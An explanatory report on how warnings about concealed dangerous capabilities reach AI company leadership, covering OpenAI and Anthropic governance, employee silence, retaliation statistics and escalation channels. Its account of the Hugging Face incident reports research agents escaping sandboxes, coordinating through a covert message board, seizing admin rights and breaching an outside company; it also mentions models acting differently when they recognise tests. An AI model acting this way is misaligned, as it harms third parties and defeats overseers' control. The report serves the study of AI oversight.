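# Escalating Concealed Dangerous AI Capabilities to a Developer's Senior Leadership

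## Who decides at an AI company and what can be hidden from them

Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority because the people lower down cannot settle it or have not done so. At an AI company, the concern may be that the company's own models have a dangerous capability that its senior leadership (the chief executive, the executives who report to the chief executive, and the board of directors) does not know about. Somebody may have hidden the capability from them, a warning may have become weaker as people passed it up, or nobody may have noticed the capability. The term "concealed capability" covers all of these cases, including those in which nobody meant to hide anything.

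The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 defines the term more narrowly, based on the computing power used in training. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for such capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

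Developers try to set capability thresholds in advance, which are the levels of capability that call for action. OpenAI has two for each field it tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI). A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new kind of danger with no ready precedent and needs safeguards during development, even if no one plans to release it. In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has reached a threshold as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, not just test scores, so people can disagree about the result, honestly or dishonestly.

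The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems well placed to commit sabotage, and the automation of research. For each threshold, the policy sets out Anthropic's own plans and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

A model can cross a capability threshold long before its public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the work a model does, and includes models that write training data, evaluate other models or do AI research inside the company, even if customers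 can use them too. The wider definition is more useful here because a public model may have a more capable internal version.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a recent example. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic decided against general release for that reason, so its leaders plainly knew about the capability. But staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

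### The chain of decision

A finding usually starts with the people who train and test a model. They can rerun a test or write up a result, but neither company's published policy gives them the power to halt the model. Above them is a safety lead, whose control over the work depends partly on practice. OpenAI's safety department has answered to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, since July 2026, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that when OpenAI tightened its rules the following month, Glaese said staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. A safety lead can therefore delay a great deal of work with the company's support, but the Preparedness Framework gives the post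 no veto of its own.

Even the team structure is in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

The next step at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders that reviews a report on a model's capabilities before any deployment the Framework covers. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper research. It can recommend safeguards but not order them. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI says leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

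At OpenAI, only the board stands above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or impose a different one. The committee is somewhat independent of management. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it in 2024, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (April 2025). Directors also have an unusual duty. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, they must consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring. They are therefore not supposed to weigh a warning against shareholders' financial interests.

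Internal models are less certain to enter this chain. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) described the committee's task as overseeing major model releases, which do not include models kept inside the company. The April 2025 Framework also covers agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI uses only internally, provided they represent a substantial increase in capability. When it is unclear whether the Framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group decides, but someone has to raise the question with the group first.

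These rules are also changing. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Framework and that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The 2025 text calls for a halt to development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and stopped many Astra-related workloads. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Someone would then have to make a decision during training, well before anyone proposes a launch.

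At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow from it. Specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, colleagues criticise the draft, and the two executives approve it. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission.

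The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves in one case, when the argument for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models add comparatively little to dangers that other developers already impose. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, but the policy gives it no general power to stop a model.

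Under Anthropic's rules, between Risk Reports, the company must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly. If concealment keeps a finding from everyone who can make that determination, the 30-day period does not start.

### Four kinds of concealment

Suppose a company is training a model it has not announced. An engineer gives the model a copy of the control software for electrical substations, and the model finds an unknown flaw and writes a working attack without help. Under OpenAI's definitions, this suggests High capability. It would be Critical if the model could do the same to many critical systems, which remains unknown. The four versions below differ only in who knows about the model.

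In the first version, the finding gets filtered out. The engineer reports it, and her manager has the test repeated ten times, sees one success, and writes "isolated result, probably an artefact". The advisory group then reads in its summary that the model is below the threshold. Everyone above the manager is now wrong about the model, although nobody has lied. The engineer's evidence needs to reach the first person or group above the manager who can call for more testing. That would be the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. The chief executive could also act on it, but would probably start by asking those same people what it meant.

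In the second case, the head of the research group reads and understands the engineer's note, but keeps the model off the list of systems due for review because a review could stall the project for months. Sending the note up the management line now delivers it to the person hiding the model. It needs to go to someone outside that line who has power over it, such as the chief executive or a safety officer with no part in the project. If the person hiding the work is the safety officer or a close deputy of the chief executive, a board member may be a safer choice. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development activities and have AI search the logs for, among other things, worrying behaviour by insiders. If this works, it would make a hidden project harder to run.

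In the third version, the chief executive has the note and the advisory group's opinion, accepts the risk, and tells the board that testing went well. A chief executive at OpenAI has the power to accept the risk, but keeping the board from reviewing that decision defeats the purpose of having a committee. Another memo to the chief executive would at most create a record that someone sent it. The right recipient is a director on the relevant committee or, at Anthropic, the Trust as well. If the board knows but the company has withheld information that a regulator is legally entitled to, the regulator is the one who lacks it.

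In the last version there is no note, because nobody ran the test, or the model did badly on it, or an agent used the skill during an experiment that nobody was watching. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that no one can test a model in every situation, and that a model which recognises a test may change its behaviour. Tests can be wrong in either direction. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the test itself heeded warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of the usual worry. Sometimes an outsider makes the discovery. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said that it learned of its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. In this version there is no one to bypass, and the first person to tell is whoever can stop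 the run and preserve the logs, normally the safety lead or the security team, followed soon after by the chief executive.

From the engineer's desk the first three versions look much the same. She reports something, and nothing happens.

### Why internal models are easier to hide

Fewer people can examine a model that stays inside the company, but it is hard to establish how few. Charnock and colleagues say developers should disclose the approximate number and seniority of employees with access, and they note that no standard procedure exists for reporting on internal models. One public figure comes from Anthropic, which promises its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the commitment because some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access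 to the models themselves, based on need and possibly security clearance. These restrictions are reasonable precautions against theft and misuse, but they also reduce the number of people who might notice a problem and report it.

Internal models may also lack safety filters. Delaney and colleagues point to "helpful-only" versions, which lack the refusals that customers encounter. Their claim is supported by Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview, which records the use of such a version in a virology trial. California's Attorney General goes further and alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while training and experimenting. No court has tested that allegation, and OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.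 An executive therefore cannot learn what an internal version can do by seeing the public version refuse a request.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies have often publicly disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

Research on internal deployment mixes observation and inference in varying proportions. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, and that Mythos Preview was in use for six weeks before its announcement. They also suggest that the internal period has been getting shorter, citing three weeks of testing for GPT-5. The evidence for this trend is weak, because three weeks is only how long METR, an outside evaluator, had access. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI may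 have been using the model for longer. They also predict, based on companies' incentives rather than observed behavior, that companies will hold back models that speed up AI research so as not to help competitors.

Stix and colleagues rely more on argument than on observation, and they say so. They read more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover internal use. The two main dangers they describe are hypothetical. In one, an AI system secretly pursues its own goals while doing the company's research. In the other, a company gathers great power unseen. They wrote in 2025 that there was no public evidence "in either direction" on whether developers use internal models with little scrutiny.

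Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure would improve safety practice. Their best example is a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence for giving skilled outsiders access, but weaker evidence for publishing summaries.

All three papers concern what outsiders can see. Their arguments seem to me to apply only partly to a chief executive, who is entitled to look at anything in the company. In practice, the chief executive relies on reports from the same small group that has used the model but, unlike the public, can ask to see more at any time.

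Outsiders now see somewhat more than they did when Stix and colleagues wrote. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November 2026, and that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine selected models, including some not yet public. The assessors receive what each evaluation needs, so they would have to learn some other way about a project that its own managers have kept off every list, perhaps through the conversations with employees that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for.

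## How a dangerous finding stays below senior leadership

A dangerous finding can stop with the person who made it, even when no manager would soften or hide her report. She may doubt that the finding is serious, or think it is and fear the consequences of saying so. If a company restricts who may know about a project, two employees can each have half of a finding and never share what they know.

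Several of these things happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and the company has published an unusually detailed account of them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Other agents had discovered during training in May that they could leave each other messages there.

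The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file | Nothing, as far as OpenAI has said |
| 26 May | Agents exploit a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this date an internal team sees an agent using the message board, and sees forbidden internet access |
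| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory | An alert leads responders to agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a way through the network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic knocks Artifactory out | Responders find the administrator-level compromise and rebuild the system. The leaders responsible for incident response are unaware of the message board. Cyber tests resume |
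| 8–13 July | Agents get back onto the internet, start a new board and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. OpenAI gets in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems | A new alert starts an investigation. On 20 July responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connect the two cases |

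OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, an internal research model that only a few of its staff had worked with.

The technical report on the incident shows that some OpenAI employees had noticed what their models were doing. The responders of 27 June had worked out how the agents were using Artifactory, but eight days later the leaders responsible for that same kind of work did not know that the board existed. This is more troubling than the account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, which was written earlier that month, after OpenAI staff described the incident at a security conference, and reported that employees did not notice for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the company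 is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. OpenAI has not explained why what the responders knew did not reach those leaders.

Each sighting had a fairly harmless explanation on its own. In May an agent was leaving notes during a training run. In June a tool detected a scan of the internal network, but the models behind it were taking a hacking test, so some hacking was to be expected. In July staff fixed an outage and a compromised server. Rebuilding the server also cleared the message board, although OpenAI had preserved the old storage. Someone who had all three facts would have known that agents meant to work alone were cooperating, had escaped to the internet and had taken over a shared system. Nobody in a position to stop the tests seems to have connected these facts before 20 July.

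Part of the trouble was that OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the text a model produces as it works through a problem, on employees' use of models for coding, and much less on research runs. There was also more activity than any team of people could have followed as it happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators had some 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

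METR's work is good evidence about the agents, but it does not show who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI's own investigation was outside METR's scope, and METR had not seen the company's report before publication, so that part of the timeline rests on OpenAI's word. The company had legal reasons to choose its words carefully, since Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena the same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its admissions that staff saw the board in May and let the test run on in June are therefore more believable than most of what a company says about itself, because they reflect badly on it.

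OpenAI says it regularly briefed its executive leadership after it had established the scope of the activity. Some executives had received emails warning about poor monitoring months earlier, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. Those warnings were about how the company ran its tests and could not have included what the agents did in May.

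### Doubt and fear

The on-call staff who let the test continue may have misjudged it. People also withhold bad news they fully understand, and psychologists have studied this for more than fifty years.

In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had students tell a fellow student that he had received a telephone call, which brought either good or bad news. The tellers readily mentioned that the news was good, but when it was bad they tended to say only that there had been a call. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". These students had no boss to fear and had done nothing wrong, so an engineer whose news could delay her manager's project has more reason to leave things out than they did. But the experiment concerned personal news between strangers, so it cannot show how often engineers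 do this.

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 34 (85 per cent) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, for instance as a troublemaker, and that valued relationships would suffer. They mentioned punishment less often. Forty interviews are too few to establish a rate for workers in general, and the 85 per cent includes anyone who had felt this way even once in their career. The reasons are more useful than the percentage, because employees can still fear for their reputations and relationships at a company that bans retaliation.

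Employees at AI companies have similar worries. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders with concerns, surveyed employees at frontier developers. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the survey in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in August 2025. About half the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, and one worried about turning minor issues into major crises. Another expected subtle consequences for using the official channel and thought dismissal less likely. Some 55 per cent did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have, or did not know where to find it. More than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and no respondent was confident that the government would understand a report and act on it.

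Koch reported these percentages without the number of respondents and while the survey was still open, so it is unclear how reliable they are. If 20 randomly chosen insiders all gave the same answer, up to 14 per cent of all insiders could still disagree with them, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 100 respondents, all in agreement, the figure would fall to 3 per cent.

The respondents were not a random sample. AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own network and also issued a public call. It collected no names or contact details, which protects respondents but makes it hard to check who answered. Those who responded were probably more worried than their colleagues, so the survey may overstate distrust. They also probably knew more about whistleblowing charities than most insiders, since one had managed to reach them, so the share of insiders who cannot name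 one may well be higher than the nine in ten the survey found. The survey shows that some insiders do not know their company's channel or trust their own judgement, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of all insiders that is. Companies' policies have also changed since the survey. Anthropic, for example, published part of its policy in December 2025.

Dismissals can add to the fear, whatever the reason for them. In October 2026, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees from its safety teams the week before, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, and that their former colleagues are now wary of speaking up. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive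 information. The public evidence does not settle who is right. But even OpenAI's version could make a cautious employee hesitate, because evidence of a dangerous capability is nearly always sensitive, and she may not know whom she can show it to.

### What the retaliation figures mean

Employees who look for advice will soon find two statistics that, presented together, make reporting internally sound reckless. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites both: 75 per cent of whistleblowers report internally first, and 95 per cent of retaliation falls on people who did so.

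Both figures go back to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law and pays some whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. AIWI's wording is narrower than the versions that circulate. The 75 per cent covers *successful* SEC cases in 2021, whereas Koch said on the podcast that more than 70 per cent of all people who end up going to the SEC had first spoken up internally. The 95 per cent covers retaliation cases *documented by the SEC*, and the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, has used it to urge caution about internal channels.

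Neither figure is the chance that someone who reports internally will face retaliation. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, 950 to their company first and 50 straight to the regulator, and one in ten in each group faces retaliation. That makes 95 cases in the first group and 5 in the second. People who reported internally account for 95 per cent of the cases, even though everyone faced the same risk, because most people go to their own company first.

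The two figures can't be combined to estimate the risk of reporting internally, because they describe different groups. The 75 per cent who started internally are a share of people whose cases succeeded in one year, while the 95 per cent are a share of people whose employers retaliated. Treating these as one group would put the individual risk for people who start internally at just over six times that of the others, but that ratio is meaningless. The SEC's records also probably miss most people who told their manager about a problem and saw it fixed, since they had little reason to contact a regulator. Adding them would lower the apparent risk of reporting internally, while adding employees who suffered retaliation and never complained, who are also missing, would raise it.

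Reporting internally may still be riskier, because it is more likely to reveal who made the report, and an employer can hardly retaliate without knowing that. The two percentages cannot measure this difference in risk, and an employee deciding what to do would learn more from her own company's record of handling reports. Koch knew of no frontier developer that told even its own staff how many reports it had received and what became of them.

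### Managers and secrecy

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Morrison and Milliken argue that many managers dislike negative feedback and believe, often without saying so, that employees are self-interested and that management knows best. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and create few ways for staff to raise criticism. Their staff then conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and managers can mistake the silence for agreement. The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own, but it explains why an executive who sincerely asks for bad news may not get any, because people two levels down are responding to their own manager.

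Small losses also add up. Suppose a finding passes through four people, and each passes on the alarming part four times out of five. It reaches the top intact only 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the executive in this example is misinformed more often than not, even if nobody in the chain is dishonest or unusually timid. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person's omissions are independent, whereas in practice people who share a boss probably leave out the same things.

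Skipping a level helps only if the employee knows enough to see that she has something worth reporting. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, recalled a former OpenAI employee writing that he often could not tell the person next to him what he was working on. Labenz also recalled Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing an open culture in which key things are still shared only with those who need to know. Such rules work only if someone already knows who needs the information, and with a new capability, nobody may have worked that out yet.

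Secrecy can also cause false alarms. Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in 2023, and its weak safety measures worried him. He asked whether there was a launch date and what level of control the model had to reach first, but the company would not tell him. When ChatGPT came out a few weeks later, he saw that OpenAI had better controls than it had told him about. He had thought the situation was worse than it was, mostly because nobody would answer his questions. An executive who receives a few overstated warnings like this may discount the next one.

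### A remedy designed for a government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways for warnings to reach the leaders of a hypothetical project in which the US government has centralised the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas) under its control. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. Her proposals draw on interviews with experts and on how other government agencies handle urgent news and dissent.

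Technical teams would have to report to the project's leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. For each capability, the list would give a test for detecting it and a reporting threshold well below the threshold for stopping work. The engineer with the substation result would then only have to check it against the list, instead of deciding whether it is serious enough to bother anyone. Half of AIWI's respondents did not trust themselves to make that judgement. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody has yet written an adequate list, and wants low reporting thresholds until someone does.

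A private company is free to set its own triggers for escalation. OpenAI is already drawing some up, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Its agents had done both by the end of May. These triggers cover misbehaviour, so a model that wrote a devastating attack at a researcher's request would not set them off. A company would also need a list of capabilities that trigger escalation.

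For emergencies, her model is the Critical Information Communications (CRITIC) system, which the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send it. The agency's system delivered the message to all recipients at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department still runs exercises that aim for delivery in under ten minutes.

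OpenAI's new arrangements have some of this speed. Its monitors are supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If those staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work. If that rule had applied on 27 June, the responders would have been expected to stop the test, because they knew the activity was real. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this claim is weaker than it sounds because the company improved the monitors knowing how the incident had unfolded.

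The main difference from CRITIC is that OpenAI's pages go to responders, who then decide whether to tell anyone higher up. On 27 June, the information went no further than the responders. A company could send its most severe alerts to the chief executive, the safety lead and the chair of the board's safety committee at the same time. It would also need someone outside research management to run the channel, as the National Security Agency ran CRITIC for messages that other departments wrote. Neither change needs a new law. The practical risk is sending too many alerts, because directors who get one every night will stop reading them. The list of findings that trigger an alert should therefore be much shorter than the list for routine reports.

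Disagreements about risk need a slower process. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends channels that require a dissent to be resolved, rather than ones that only inform leaders of it. Her best example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews an employee's technical objection. Ideally, its members know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. In her version, a surrogate can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal the result.

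A company would find this harder to copy. So few people worked with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack that a surrogate would not hide the objector's identity for long. It would also be difficult to find three experts who understand such a model and do not answer to the same executives. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the expertise but is not independent. A company could let the employee appeal to a board committee and require it to reply with written reasons. Directors would then at least learn of the dispute, even if they sided with management.

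Her boldest suggestion is that any member of the technical staff should be able to halt a training run. A single designated contact would carry out the order, and the employee might have to justify it within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She compares this to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. She admits that a saboteur could misuse this power, and offers a milder version in which staff request a pause and another team rules on it quickly. OpenAI already lets the responders it pages end an experiment, but many other employees might notice a problem. A government project with no domestic rivals could tolerate a few needless halts, but a company that fears falling behind a competitor would be more reluctant, though an hour's pause is short compared with the two weeks of training that OpenAI gave up after the attack.

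## Choosing whom to tell

An employee who cannot stop a training run herself has to persuade someone who can. For each possible recipient, she needs to consider whether that person can stop the work, can understand the evidence, and has no part in the concealment, and whether she can reach them without alerting the people hiding the work.

Whom to tell depends partly on what that person will do next. An executive who hears something alarming about a project will often start by asking its manager for an explanation. If the manager is hiding the work, this gives him time to delete logs or prepare a story. If nobody is hiding anything, there is no reason for secrecy, and it is better for everyone on the project to hear quickly.

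### Seven possible recipients

A line manager can usually pause the team's work and knows the model well enough to see what a result means. But he is also the person most likely to have softened an earlier report, and if he is involved in the concealment, telling him reveals that someone has discovered it.

A safety officer should understand the evidence at least as well. The officer's formal power is greater at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Who approved the last risk assessment also matters, because an officer who signed it has a reason to doubt a new finding that contradicts it, even if he is honest.

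The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, cannot halt a model but can tell the executives and the board that they must. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a company's lawyer represents the company, not its executives. A lawyer who knows that someone there is breaking the law in a way likely to seriously harm the company should normally take the matter higher, if necessary to the board. However, the general counsel is not the employee's lawyer and usually works closely with the chief executive. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* criticises OpenAI's policy on raising concerns for leaving unclear how separate the process is from the legal department, human resources and the executives. AIWI also points out that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't use attorney-client privilege to keep its investigations out of court.

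Counsel can be very useful for checking a claim about legal advice. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had cleared a GPT model to skip a safety review. According to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, she contacted Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and made sure that the model went through the review. This is one witness's account, but contacting Kwon, as she describes it, was quick and needed no knowledge of the model.

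A chief executive can stop almost anything and summon people to explain the evidence, but it is hard for an employee to find out what the chief executive already knows. In 2024 Altman said he had been unaware that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back departing employees' equity. According to AIWI, Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provisions and signed off on them. An employee several levels below him could not have established what he knew before deciding whether to write to him.

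An independent director, who does not work for the company, cannot stop a model alone because a board acts by vote, but can ask questions, inspect company records and raise the matter with colleagues. Directors' technical knowledge varies a great deal. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the directors who joined after the upheaval of November 2023 worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors.

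A board committee has more authority than one director and can hire experts. But its papers often pass through company staff, so a formal submission is harder to keep confidential than a conversation with the committee's chair. Independence also depends on who is named as the contact. In 2024 an Anthropic employee explained publicly that anyone who distrusted the Responsible Scaling Officer could report to the board instead, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister.

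Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from management than any of these. It has little direct control over the work, but it chooses directors.

| Recipient | Can stop the work? | Understands the evidence? | Free of involvement? | Reachable quietly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Only the team's own work | Yes, usually | Least certain | Not if the manager is involved |
| Safety officer | Jointly at Anthropic; no formal veto at OpenAI | Yes | Usually, but may have approved the earlier assessment | Usually |
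| General counsel | No, but can press those who can | The law, more than the model | Uncertain | Partly; may have to inform executives |
| Chief executive | Yes | With help from staff | Uncertain | Partly; likely to ask the project's managers |
| Independent director | Not alone | Varies | Likely | Yes, by direct contact |
| Board committee | Through the full board | Varies, but can hire experts | Likely, if no executives sit on it | Less easily, because staff may handle its papers |
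| Anthropic's Trust | No general power | Varies, but can call in reviewers | Likely | Yes, if she can contact a trustee directly |

Nobody in the table passes all four tests in every case. The employee may therefore need to tell two people, one who can judge the evidence and one who can act on it.

### The India test

Much of the public evidence about who told whom at OpenAI comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk's lawyers used testimony from former insiders to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor. The witnesses were under oath, but each side's lawyers chose their questions to help their own case.

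The earliest of the four warnings, which did not begin with a memo, involved a joint Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. They later used the board for GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald.

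Microsoft denied this when the story came out, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted. Microsoft later changed its account and told The New York Times that a small Bing trial had included an early version of the model, without prior review by the safety board. The main fact therefore no longer seems to be in dispute, but what Altman knew and when is less certain.

The Wall Street Journal reported that an employee told an independent OpenAI director about the test after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting without mentioning it, according to Windows Central's summary of the article, *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. The employee had picked someone outside management who could compare the employee's account with what the board had just heard. The director didn't need to understand GPT-4 to assess the complaint,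 which was that a required approval was missing.

But Microsoft, which OpenAI's board does not control, was running the test, and the director heard about it only after it had begun. These accounts don't show that the conversation stopped anything, but it did affect the board's trust in the CEO. According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, then a director, later testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", although she was speaking of his conduct in general.

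### Sutskever's memo

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent a 52-page memo about Altman to the independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and McCauley. They had asked him for it after earlier conversations, and he thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. The memo was about the chief executive's behaviour, though one part concerned the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model.

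Sutskever explained his choice of recipients in a deposition in October 2025, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial text posted on the forum LessWrong. He left Altman out because he believed that, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also used a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. By November 2023 the board had six members, so Sutskever and the three recipients formed a majority.

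This got the warning to people who could act on it, and they dismissed Altman on 17 November. The secrecy also meant that hardly anyone checked the evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever said he had fully believed what she told him. He repeated a story about Altman's departure from an earlier job, which Murati had heard from a colleague, Brad Lightcap. He did not ask Lightcap about it, and he did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. When a lawyer asked why he had not approached people the memo named, he said it had not occurred to him.

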